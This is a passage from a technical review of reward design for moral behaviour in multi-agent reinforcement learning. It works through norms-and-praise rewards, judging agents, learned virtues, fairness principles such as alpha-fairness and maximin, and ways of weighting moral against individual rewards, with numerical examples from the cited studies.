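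To bring in the missing part, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a moral value in two pieces. The first is a set of norms, each of which forbids, permits or requires an action under some condition and sets a penalty for breaking it. The second is a function that rates how praiseworthy an action is. The agent's reward becomes

R = R₀ + R_N + R_E

where R₀ is the individual reward, R_N is minus the sum of the penalties for broken norms, and R_E is the praise for good actions. R_E never falls below zero, so an act that is merely a little bad costs nothing unless a norm forbids it. A policy counts as ethical if it never incurs a penalty and collects as much praise as possible. A sequential moral dilemma is then a game in which such policies exist for all the agents, but at least one Nash equilibrium is not ethical.

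In the civility game, the researchers set a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in a wastebasket. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Training lasted 3,000 episodes, followed by 1,000 episodes of testing. They repeated this 300 times for each set of rewards.

| Rewards | Average steps to destination | Episodes with an injury | Episodes ending with garbage in a wastebasket |
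|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Individual and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Individual, penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty ended the violence but left the street untidy more than half the time. Adding praise fixed the untidiness with almost no extra delay. The game is very small, with only two agents and one piece of garbage, but it shows why a designer might want both signals.

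*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a philosophical reason for rewarding praiseworthy acts separately. Some acts, such as charity, are good to do but not wrong to omit. If acts can only be required, permitted or forbidden, charity must be either a duty or morally neutral. With a separate reward, an agent can learn to be charitable without being penalised for every missed opportunity.

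In this later version, which trains a single agent, each broken norm costs 1 point and a highly praiseworthy act earns 1 point. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises the sum will behave ethically, provided that some policy breaks no norms and also earns the most praise possible. This condition fails if the only way to feed a hungry neighbour is to steal from another. The praise for giving then cancels the penalty for stealing, so the agent scores the same whether it steals the food to give away or leaves it alone.

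Applying the split to the food store again requires a baseline. A norm against taking too much needs a limit, perhaps 3.33 units while anyone else is short. The designer also has to define praise carefully. Suppose an agent earns praise for giving food to anyone below 4 units, and all three agents have 3.33. If A gives B one unit, A is left short, so B can earn praise by giving it back. They could pass the same unit back and forth indefinitely, earning praise for each gift without anyone becoming better fed.

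### Judging agents

Such loopholes and mistakes, like the reversed sign in the over-consumption reward, are hard to see in a numerical reward unless someone can read the formulas. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) replaces the formula with judging agents, separate programs that apply symbolic rules to what the learning agents do. The judges do not learn; people write their rules, and the learning agents discover by trial and error how to satisfy those rules.

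In the smart grid, each judge represents one moral value, such as affordability or inclusiveness. After the learning agents act, each judge examines the situation and the action and identifies which parts of the behaviour are acceptable. It turns this assessment into a number, and the numbers from all the judges together form the learning agent's reward.

Suppose an office is already comfortable while several households are not. It draws heavily on the local plant, gives nothing back from its battery and buys nothing from the national grid. A judge for inclusiveness might mark the first two choices as wrong, and a judge for environmental sustainability might mark the third as right. If each judge's number were the share it marked as right among the choices its rules covered, the inclusiveness judge would give 0 and the sustainability judge 1. These rules are only an illustration, but they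 show the advantage of the method, which is that a resident who disagrees with the result can find the rule responsible and argue about it.

Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, built two kinds of judge: one applies logical rules, and the other uses arguments for and against a behaviour, where one argument can defeat another. Chaput considers the second kind especially good at preventing agents from earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend. For example, the argument that all the buildings are cold could defeat the argument that an outcome is fair because they are all equally comfortable. The smart grid's equity reward cannot make that exception. Designers can also add or remove a moral value by adding or removing its judge, without rewriting the others.

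In the smart-grid experiments, Chaput and colleagues found that agents learned to comply with the judges' rules, and did so again when the rules changed during training. This is good evidence that verdicts can work as a training signal, but weaker evidence that the agents became fair, because their behaviour was tested against the same rules that produced their rewards. A judge for harm would also need someone to write a baseline rule that separates taking a fair amount from taking too much.

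Rules with sharp limits can make learning harder, much as a survival threshold does. If a judge rejects any consumption above 3.33 units, an agent that takes 9 gets the same verdict as one that takes 4.

### Learned virtues

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave agents character traits instead of judges. Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each represented by a number between −1 and 1. For courage, −1 is cowardice and 1 is recklessness, and the agent is meant to learn a good balance from experience.

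The agents live in a simulation called BridgeWorld. Every day they cross a bridge from a central island to look for food, which grows on only one of four outer islands at a time. They have a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way. An agent in the water drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge rescues it, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for food when hungry.

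An agent's virtues determine how it responds. It attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, shares food if its generosity is above zero, and tells a questioner where the food is if its honesty is above zero and it knows the answer. After each response, the agent strengthens the relevant virtue if the result helped its goals and weakens it if the result hindered them.

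Stenseke compared three kinds of goal in populations of 100 agents over 1,000 days, repeating each experiment ten times. Selfish agents gained from ignoring requests for help. A second group sought praise and avoided blame from those they dealt with. A third group had a mixture of selfish and selfless goals. An index of the death rate was 3.04 for the selfish agents, 2.22 for the praise-seekers, 1.84 for the mixed group and 2.45 for agents that did not learn.

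The praise-seekers did little better than the agents that did not learn, because praise encouraged them to attempt hopeless rescues and give away food they needed themselves. The agents giving the praise shared none of these losses. In the civility game, where praise worked well, the good deed took only a few steps. When helping is dangerous, a reward for praiseworthy acts has to account for what the helper risks or gives up. The agents that did not learn were also a stronger comparison than they might seem, because new agents usually inherited the average virtues of two others, so the most self-sacrificing tended to die out.

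Stenseke also let agents copy the virtues of others that shared their goals and had been more successful at achieving them. This spread whatever behavior the goals rewarded, good or bad. It raised the selfish group's death rate from 3.04 to 4.08 and lowered the mixed group's only slightly, to 1.80.

Virtues give designers less direct control than judging agents do. A designer can give a judge a rule against lying, but in BridgeWorld an agent becomes honest only if honesty serves its goals, and honesty made no difference for the selfish agents. Stenseke points out that each kind of request involves only one virtue, so the agents never have to choose between, say, honesty and generosity.

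BridgeWorld is also an unusual tragedy of the commons. Every agent that reaches the right island gets food, however many others are there, so no agent can harm the rest by eating too much. Agents can harm others by lying, and they can fail to help, but they never have to decide how much to take from a shrinking supply.

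## Choosing a principle of fairness

A designer who wants agents to share a scarce supply fairly has to decide what a fair division is, and the usual principles disagree. Suppose two households have 10 units of energy between them. Household A is well insulated and turns each unit into 2 units of comfort. Household B is draughty and gets only 1. (Comfort has no upper limit in this example, unlike the 0-to-1 score in the smart grid.)

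Giving A everything produces the largest total comfort, with 20 for A and 0 for B. Maximin, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, gives A 3.33 units and B 6.67, so both have a comfort of 6.67. Proportional fairness gives each household 5 units, resulting in a comfort of 10 for A and 5 for B.

Proportional fairness compares percentage changes. A division x is proportionally fair if, for every other possible division y,

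Σᵢ (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) / uᵢ(x) ≤ 0

where uᵢ is agent i's comfort. Going from 10 and 5 to 6.67 each costs A 33% and gains B 33%, so the changes cancel out. Going the other way, A gains 50% and B loses only 25%, so the equal comforts are not proportionally fair. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, note that the proportionally fair division also maximises the product of the agents' comforts. The product is 50 for 10 and 5, about 44 for 6.67 each, and 0 for 20 and 0.

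### One formula for all three

Network engineers divide bandwidth between users with a formula called α-fairness, which contains all three principles. It converts each agent's comfort z into

U(z) = z^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log z when α = 1

and selects the division with the largest sum. At α = 0 this is simply total comfort, and at α = 1 it is proportional fairness. As α grows, the sum depends more and more on the worst-off agent, and in the limit the rule becomes maximin. For the two households, the best division makes A's comfort 2^(1/α) times B's.

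| α | Energy for A | A's comfort | B's comfort | Total comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 8.28 | 5.86 | 14.14 |
| Infinity (maximin) | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 |

The share of the total lost on the way down the last column is the price of fairness, which a later section covers.

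*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) contrasts formulas of this kind with methods that measure inequality separately, for instance with the Gini index, and then combine that measure with the total. The second approach can jump abruptly from one extreme to the other. Suppose a designer subtracts k times the Gini index from the households' total comfort. The best division still gives everything to A if k is below 13.3 and makes the two households' comfort exactly equal if k is above 13.3, so no value of k selects a compromise such as 10 and 5.

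A designer can also limit inequality, as a later section discusses. One fairness condition in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026), a paper on planning routes for several agents, is that no two agents' welfare may differ by more than a small amount ε. Like the Gini index, this condition does not depend on how high the agents' welfare is, so it needs to be combined with another objective.

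### When needs differ

Maximising the total puts each unit of energy where it does the most good, but it leaves B cold just because B's house is draughty. Xu and colleagues give a starker example: if only the total counts, a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The problem is less severe when needs can be satisfied. If A has no use for more than 4 units, the largest total comes from giving B the other 6, which leaves A with a comfort of 8 and B with 6.

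Proportional fairness needs no common scale, which helps when nobody knows how to compare one household's comfort with another's. If B measured its comfort in units a tenth of the size, all the percentages would stay the same, and so would the division. For the same reason, the rule doesn't compensate B for its draughts. B gets 5 units whether its house turns each one into 1 unit of comfort or 0.1. The rule does prevent anyone from being left with nothing when there is an alternative, because the logarithm falls without limit as comfort approaches zero.

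Maximin compensates B for its draughty house, but it puts no limit on what A must give up. If B got only 0.1 units of comfort from each unit of energy, maximin would give it about 9.5 of the 10 units. Compared with proportional fairness, this would raise B's comfort from 0.5 to about 0.95 and lower A's from 10 to the same level.

The principles also differ in which false claims benefit an agent. If the aim is the largest total, B can get all the energy by claiming that each unit gives it 3 units of comfort. Under maximin, B can get 8 units instead of 6.67 by exaggerating the draughts and claiming only 0.5 units of comfort per unit of energy. Under proportional fairness, neither claim changes the division in this example, which is an advantage where agents report their own needs.

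All three principles, like the smart grid's equality measure, count a school as one agent. A designer can multiply each agent's term in the α-fair sum by the number of people it represents, but this has no effect in the maximin limit, where only the worst-off agent's comfort counts.

### Envy and guilt

An older method gives each agent a dislike of inequality, and leaves the group to work out a division. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

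uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. The term with a penalizes the agent for having less than others, as a simple model of envy, and the term with b penalizes it for having more, as a model of guilt. Since agents collect rewards at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less.

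They got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. With both terms included and comforts of 10 and 5, A's reward would be 10 − 0.25 = 9.75 and B's would be 5 − 25 = −20. Giving B one more unit of energy would lower A's comfort by 2 and narrow the gap by 3, which would reduce A's guilt penalty by only 0.15, so A would not share. B's reward would rise by 25 if A lost 5 units of comfort and nobody gained any.

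Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt separately in groups of five agents playing two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest closely resembles Perolat and colleagues' apple field. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing directly. In both games, an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Purely self-interested agents did badly in both games.

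Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents were guilt-prone, two of them cleaned regularly, and everyone had more apples to collect. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. These fines wasted a great deal of the group's reward. Guilt avoided this waste, but guilt-prone agents were easy to exploit, so it worked only if most of the group had the trait.

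The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. A guilt penalty normally arrives soon after an agent takes too much, whereas the damage to the apple supply shows up much later, so the penalty makes it easier for the agent to learn the connection between taking too much and its consequences.

Envy can also lead to harm. In a two-player game, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer one could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing.

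### Comparing agents in different positions

Hughes and colleagues' formula compares raw rewards, which makes sense only if the agents start from similar positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) shows how the comparison can go wrong, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them, and one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the prisoner with the conviction betrays the other, who cooperates, the traitor gets 5 years and the cooperator gets 3, so comparing sentences makes the traitor look like the victim. An agent that dislikes inequality would then have a reason to betray the other just to close the gap.

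Their remedy is to place each agent's running total e on its own scale before comparing it with anyone else's:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

In the example, the betrayed prisoner now scores 0 and the traitor scores 1. Demir and colleagues also give more weight to the social penalties of agents with a larger effect on the environment, and let agents rely on local feedback instead of seeing everyone's rewards. In versions of the standard games where agents had unequal positions, their agents learned to cooperate faster than agents trained with the existing methods.

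Rescaling works well for judging who is cooperating, but poorly for judging who is in need. Household A's comfort could reach at most 20 and household B's at most 10, so rescaling would treat 10 for A and 5 for B as equal, and the comparison would again ignore B's draughts. The minimum and maximum also come from what each agent has experienced so far, so a household that has never had more than a little heating would appear well off whenever it had that little.

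### Altruism and proportional fairness

Xu and colleagues combine proportional fairness with an adjustable degree of altruism. Each agent tries to maximise

log Vᵢ + c · Σ log Vⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own expected long-term reward, the sum runs over the other agents, and c is its altruism. At c = 0 it is selfish, and at c = 1 all the agents have the same objective.

For two-player social dilemmas, they calculate how much altruism is needed. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for betraying a player who cooperates, and S the payoff for being betrayed. If betrayal is tempting (T > R), mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when

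c ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

With R = 3, T = 4 and S = 1, c must be at least 0.26. If S is only 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.08, because the logarithm makes it much worse to leave someone with almost nothing. That property is desirable in a method meant to prevent harm.

But reaching the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. If each player gets 2 when both betray and S = 1, mutual betrayal is also an equilibrium at every level of altruism up to 1, so learning agents could settle on it.

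Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Cleanup, each with its own neural networks and a limited view of the map. With c = 1, agents trained for proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode by the end. Agents trained to maximise the sum of rewards levelled off near 40, and their Gini index was close to 0.8 because only two of the seven learned to harvest.

The fair agents seem to have earned a higher total reward than the agents trained to maximise it. This should be impossible if both groups had found the best policies for their objectives, so the agents trained on the sum must have failed to find theirs. Xu and colleagues say that, as often happens with a shared score, the other agents' rewards obscured the effect of each agent's own actions. The fair objective divides each agent's contribution by its expected reward, which reduces this interference.

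The same problem may explain why full altruism did worst when Xu and colleagues varied c. The best results came at c = 0.7. At 0.2, the agents were less inclined to coordinate on cleaning, and the harvest fell. The researchers acknowledge that the supply was generous for seven agents, so these results don't show how the method would work in a real shortage.

### Training for any value of α

In a follow-up, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to other values of α. For each joint action, their algorithm estimates every agent's advantage Aⱼ, meaning how much better that action is for agent j than what the current policies would usually give it. It then adds up the advantages, giving less weight to agents that are already doing well:

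A_fair = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α

The small constant ν, set at 0.1 in the experiments, keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose A and B have expected comforts of 10 and 5, and an action would move one more unit of energy to A, raising A's comfort by 2 and lowering B's by 1. Without ν, the action scores 2 − 1 = 1 at α = 0, so the agents learn to favour it. At α = 1 it scores 2/10 − 1/5 = 0. At α = 2 it scores 2/100 − 1/25 = −0.02, so they learn to avoid it.

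The agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each takes into account the changes earlier agents have just made, and changes its own policy only slightly. Xu and colleagues prove that under this procedure the group's fair objective never falls, and that any set of policies the agents settle on is a Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee covers only the fair objective, which all the agents share. At equilibrium, no agent can improve that objective by changing its behavior alone. A selfish agent might still gain by taking more, and the group could be stuck with a poor division that would improve only if two agents changed together. The proof assumes positive rewards and exact calculations, but the two practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, rely on neural-network estimates. Both versions also require a full view of the environment.

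The researchers tested α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the total, and their Gini index was lower. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal results. In Cleanup, the fair versions collected barely more apples, and the team's earlier method, which has no such proof, seemed to do better.

Training became unstable above α = 1. If one agent's expected reward is half another's, its gains count 2.8 times as much as the other's at α = 1.5 and 32 times as much at α = 5. An agent may be the worst off because it is learning badly, and its unreliable estimates then have the most influence on everyone's training. Maximin may therefore be hard to reach by raising α, even if the designer is sure it is the right principle.

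### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, take a more direct route to maximin, which they draw from the philosopher John Rawls. Their method, RAWL·E, adds a small reward or penalty after each action:

1. The agent records the lowest well-being in the group.
2. It acts, and records the lowest well-being again.
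3. If the minimum has risen, the agent receives 0.4 on top of its ordinary reward. If the minimum has fallen, it loses 0.4, and otherwise nothing changes.
4. The agent learns from the combined reward with DQN.

A separate module records the agent's habits as if–then rules, and counts a rule as a social norm once 90% of the agents follow it. Under one norm that emerged, healthy agents with berries to spare threw a berry to a neighbour with low well-being.

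The article defines the penalty in two ways. The formula applies it when the minimum falls, which resembles a rule against harm. The description of the experiments applies it when the agent could have raised the minimum but did not, which resembles a duty to help. The formula has a practical flaw. Every agent's health declines at each step, so the minimum can fall when nobody has done anything wrong.

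Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that gather berries on a grid. An agent can eat a berry, keep it or throw it to another agent. In the allotment scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. Ordinary DQN agents served as the comparison group. Each group played 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Allotment scenario, average per episode | Ordinary DQN | RAWL·E |
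|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality halved, and the lowest well-being rose by about 50% with no loss in total well-being. Well-being is measured as the estimated number of days an agent has left to live, based on its health and the berries in its bag. The differences in berries eaten, in total and by the agent that ate least, were not statistically significant. The worst-off agents clearly had more food in reserve or better health, but it is less clear that they ate more.

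The estimate is also hard to interpret in absolute terms. With the published settings, an agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so it should survive 500 steps without food. Yet some groups died out before step 50, which suggests that at least one of the published settings is wrong.

The ordinary agents were not selfish, since they received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, but they received 1.0 for eating one. A RAWL·E agent received only 0.8 for eating, a value Woodgate and colleagues chose so that their agents would not simply have more reward available. If it threw a berry that raised the minimum, it received 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so helping the worst-off gave it a slightly higher immediate reward than eating.

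This makes the result less surprising and leaves open how much of it came from the 0.4 and how much from the lower reward for eating. The experiment also cannot show whether the 0.4 would produce sharing without the existing reward for throwing.

RAWL·E agents need to know how well off every other agent is. They could not know this in the smart grid, where a building cannot see the lowest comfort level. The bonus for raising the minimum is 0.4 regardless of the size of the improvement, so rescuing a starving neighbour earns the same as helping it a little. If two agents are tied for worst off, helping only one of them earns no bonus, because the minimum does not change.

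### Combining several principles

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) extends this idea to several principles at once. After each action, an agent using the paper's method, PriENE, checks whether the group's total well-being has risen, whether the lowest well-being of any agent has risen, and whether the agents' well-being has moved closer to the average. Each check produces a reward, a penalty or nothing, and the agent adds the mean of the three to its ordinary reward.

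An experiment compared PriENE with agents that followed a single principle, in a version of the berry game where each agent could collect only one colour of berry and some colours were more plentiful than others. Each type of group played 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Agents' principle | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
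| Largest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Equality | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri highlight that PriENE beat each principle on the measure that should have favored that principle. On average, PriENE had a lower Gini index than the equality agents, a higher minimum than the maximin agents and a higher total than the agents pursuing the largest total. But the equality agents had the highest minimum overall, at 3.23, and the maximin agents had the highest total, at 79.51.

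The claim is also easier to satisfy than it seems, because some of the single-principle agents did badly at their own aim. The maximin agents raised the minimum only from 2.06 under self-interest to 2.09. This may be because the agents learned from changes in well-being after each action, while the researchers measured the berries accumulated over a whole episode. The gaps of 0.01 in the Gini index and 1.5 berries in the total are small, and Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report no significance tests for them. PriENE looks like a reasonable compromise, but the evidence that it outperforms the principles it combines is weak.

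Averaging the principles also does not balance them evenly. Suppose households A and B have comfort levels of 10 and 5, and A gives B one unit of energy, which changes the levels to 8 and 6. The total falls, but the minimum rises and the gap narrows. If the three signals are the same size, their average rewards the transfer, because two are positive and one is negative. The same is true of each further transfer until both households reach 6.67, so in this case averaging gives the same result as maximin.

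Woodgate and Ajmeri mention that a designer could instead penalise any action that even one principle counts against. Starting from 10 for A and 5 for B, the designer would then penalise giving B more energy, because it lowers the total, and giving A more, because it lowers the minimum. The households would therefore stay at 10 and 5, and they would also stay at almost any other starting point in the range from 20 for A and 0 for B to 6.67 each.

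## Weighing need against moral value

An agent learns from a single number, so a designer with both an individual reward and a moral reward must combine them. In many of the studies that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, the moral signal was another reward alongside those for the agent's task.

Chaput and colleagues tried two mixtures in the smart grid. Both combine a score for avoiding over-consumption, R_oc, with the agent's own comfort:

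sum = 0.8 × R_oc + 0.2 × comfort

product = R_oc × comfort

Suppose an agent scores 0.1 for avoiding over-consumption and 0.9 for comfort. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the product of the two scores is 0.09. If the scores are swapped, so that the agent is considerate but cold, the sum rises to 0.74 and the product stays at 0.09. A high score can make up for a low one in a sum, but the product stays low if either score is low.

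In the medium-sized neighbourhood, with needs that varied over the year, the QSOM algorithm averaged 0.84 on the sum and 0.81 on the product. If restraint and comfort both lie between 0 and 1, agents could reach 0.84 on the sum with perfect restraint and an average comfort of only 0.2, but 0.81 on the product would require both to average at least 0.81. The product score is much better evidence that the agents served both aims, although a few households could be cold despite a high average on either measure.

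The product has its own problems. It works only with scores that are never negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, and difference rewards are often negative. An agent with a comfort of 0 also gets no reward for reducing its overuse. The product also depends on when the agent gets each score. An agent that scores 1 and 0 in one hour and 0 and 1 in the next gets a product of 0 both times, whereas an agent that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25 each hour, even though their average scores are the same.

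### What a weighted sum cannot find

Suppose an agent has three possible policies:

| Policy | Individual value | Moral value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10w |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4w |

The moral weight, w, multiplies the moral reward before the designer adds it to the individual reward. C beats A only if w is above 1.5, and it beats B only if w is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so the designer can't get the compromise by adjusting w. If C's individual and moral rewards were both 6, C would beat A and B at any weight between 0.67 and 1.5.

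None of the three policies is worse than another on both counts, so all three are on the Pareto front. A weighted sum can select only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of the points on a plot of individual value against moral value. The hull leaves out C here, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives other examples where it leaves out part of the front.

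An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between A and B averages 5 on each objective, which is better than C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that, if policies may be random, weighted sums can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once. But the coin toss is optimal only at w = 1, where it ties with A and B at a score of 10. Training therefore does not favor the mixture, and the agent may settle on A or B instead.

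The coin toss is also good only on average. On half the days the agent behaves perfectly, and on the other half it ignores the moral value and harms others. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) looked for this effect in Craftax, a survival game with a single learning agent. Violations included killing harmless animals and cutting too much wood. They trained some agents on weighted sums, with moral weights from 0.1 to 10, and others on a formula that judged every episode separately and allowed one violation in each. The methods looked the same on average game score and average violations. But among agents with similar average game scores, the weighted-sum agents averaged 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, while the others averaged 1.04.

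Some non-linear formulas can select a policy like C. Chebyshev scalarisation, for example, measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal on each objective and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both objectives, the largest shortfall is 10 for A and B but 6 for C, so the formula picks C. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), this formula found policies that weighted sums missed, but it did worse than weighted sums in one of two experiments, and both methods missed many good policies.

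Non-linear formulas also make learning harder when they apply to an agent's total rewards. Standard learning methods assume that the combined rewards add up from step to step, but *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that with these formulas they do not. The agent must consider the rewards it has already collected to tell which action is best.

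### A weight that puts the moral value first

None of this is a problem for a designer who doesn't want a compromise. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) develops ethical embedding, a method for a single agent that should respect a moral value completely and serve its own need only as far as that allows. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022) extends the method to several agents.

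Suppose the agent has a fourth policy, D, with an individual value of 3 and a moral value of 10. D is as good as B morally and better for the agent, so it is the policy the designer wants. It beats A when 3 + 10w is greater than 10, so w must be above 0.7. At those weights it also beats B and C. Because D has the highest possible moral value, it lies at the end of the convex hull, so the agent will always choose it if the weight is large enough.

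With several agents, each one's reward is

Rᵢ = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

The terms are the individual reward, the penalty and the praise, as in the civility game. All agents have the same moral weight and receive the same penalty or praise for the same action, but no action can bring both.

An agent's policy is ethical if, given what the others do, it achieves the best possible totals for both penalties and praise. It is best-ethical if it also serves the agent's own need better than any other ethical policy. In the example, B and D are ethical and D is best-ethical. A policy that is best-ethical whatever the other agents do is best-ethically-dominant. If every agent has such a policy, these policies together form a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium.

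The main result, Theorem 1, states that in a finite game with such an equilibrium, some positive moral weight makes that equilibrium dominant in the game with combined rewards. Each agent then does not need to predict the others' behaviour or trust them.

To sketch the proof, suppose that an agent that abandons the moral policy gains G in individual reward and loses L in moral reward. When w is greater than G/L, the weighted moral loss exceeds the gain. For policy A in the example, G is 7 and L is 10, so the threshold is 0.7. A finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and a weight above it rules out every morally worse policy. The remaining policies are equally good morally, so the agent chooses between them according to its own need.

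In the 2022 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues required a successful weight to make every Nash equilibrium of the new game best-ethical. In a later version, they required only that at least one dominant equilibrium be best-ethical. The difference matters when an agent is indifferent between its moral policy and another one, because the group may then settle on an equilibrium the designer did not want. If the moral policy is strictly better for every agent, no other equilibrium exists.

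### Finding the smallest weight

Any weight above the threshold works in theory, but Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, give three reasons to look for the smallest one. Extra rewards may take resources to provide, designers should change an environment as little as they can, and very large rewards can make training unstable, so that agents stop learning to pursue their own goals. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise describes the aim as interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible.

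The procedure breaks the game into problems for one agent at a time:

1. For each agent, fix the policies of all the others. Any policies will do, even standing still.
2. Find the agent's best policy when the moral reward has strict priority over the individual reward. These policies together form the target equilibrium.
3. For each agent, fix the others again, this time at their target policies, and calculate the smallest moral weight at which the agent's own target policy is optimal.
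4. Give every agent the largest of these weights.

The second step can ignore what the other agents will actually do, because a dominant policy is the best reply to anything. The third step tests each agent only against others that already behave morally, which is enough for a Nash equilibrium but not for a dominant one. The method therefore also requires that the target be a dominant equilibrium at any weight where it is a Nash equilibrium (Condition 1). This means that no agent may need a stronger incentive when the others misbehave.

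In some situations, a few agents can fulfil the moral value for everyone. If a child falls into a shallow pond, one rescuer is enough, and a passer-by is most tempted to walk on when somebody else is already helping. An incentive that overcomes this temptation will also work when nobody is helping.

A shared resource can easily have the opposite pattern. Suppose an agent that holds back loses 1 unit of food if the others hold back too, but 3 units if they don't, because they leave nothing for later. Taking too much always brings a moral penalty of 1. The procedure would find a weight just above 1, and at that weight each agent would still take too much whenever the others did. Theorem 1 guarantees that a sufficient weight exists, and here any weight above 3 is enough, but the procedure would not find one.

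### The Ethical Gathering Game

The researchers tested the method in a small game about beneficence. Two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 squares, three of which grow apples. An apple square with no apple or agent on it has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, but one is stronger and always gets the apple if both step onto the same one. Either agent can put apples into a donation box or take them out.

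| Event | Reward | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 | Individual |
| Gathering an apple | +1 | Individual |
| Donating an apple | −1 | Individual |
| Taking from the box with 10 or more apples | −1 | Moral (penalty) |
| Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | +0.7 | Moral (praise) |

An agent that donates a spare apple loses 1 in individual reward and gains 0.7w in moral reward, so its immediate reward is 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if w is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. When w is lower, a well-fed agent gets more reward by keeping its apples, no matter how hungry its neighbour is.

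For a five-apple box, the procedure gave a weight of 2.6 for the weaker agent and 1.6 for the stronger one, so both agents received 2.6. The researchers had expected the weaker agent to need the stronger incentive, because it gathers less efficiently. Both weights are above 1.43, probably because donating also uses a step that the agent could have spent reaching another apple. At a weight of 2.6, a donation earns 0.82, still less than the 1 point for gathering an apple.

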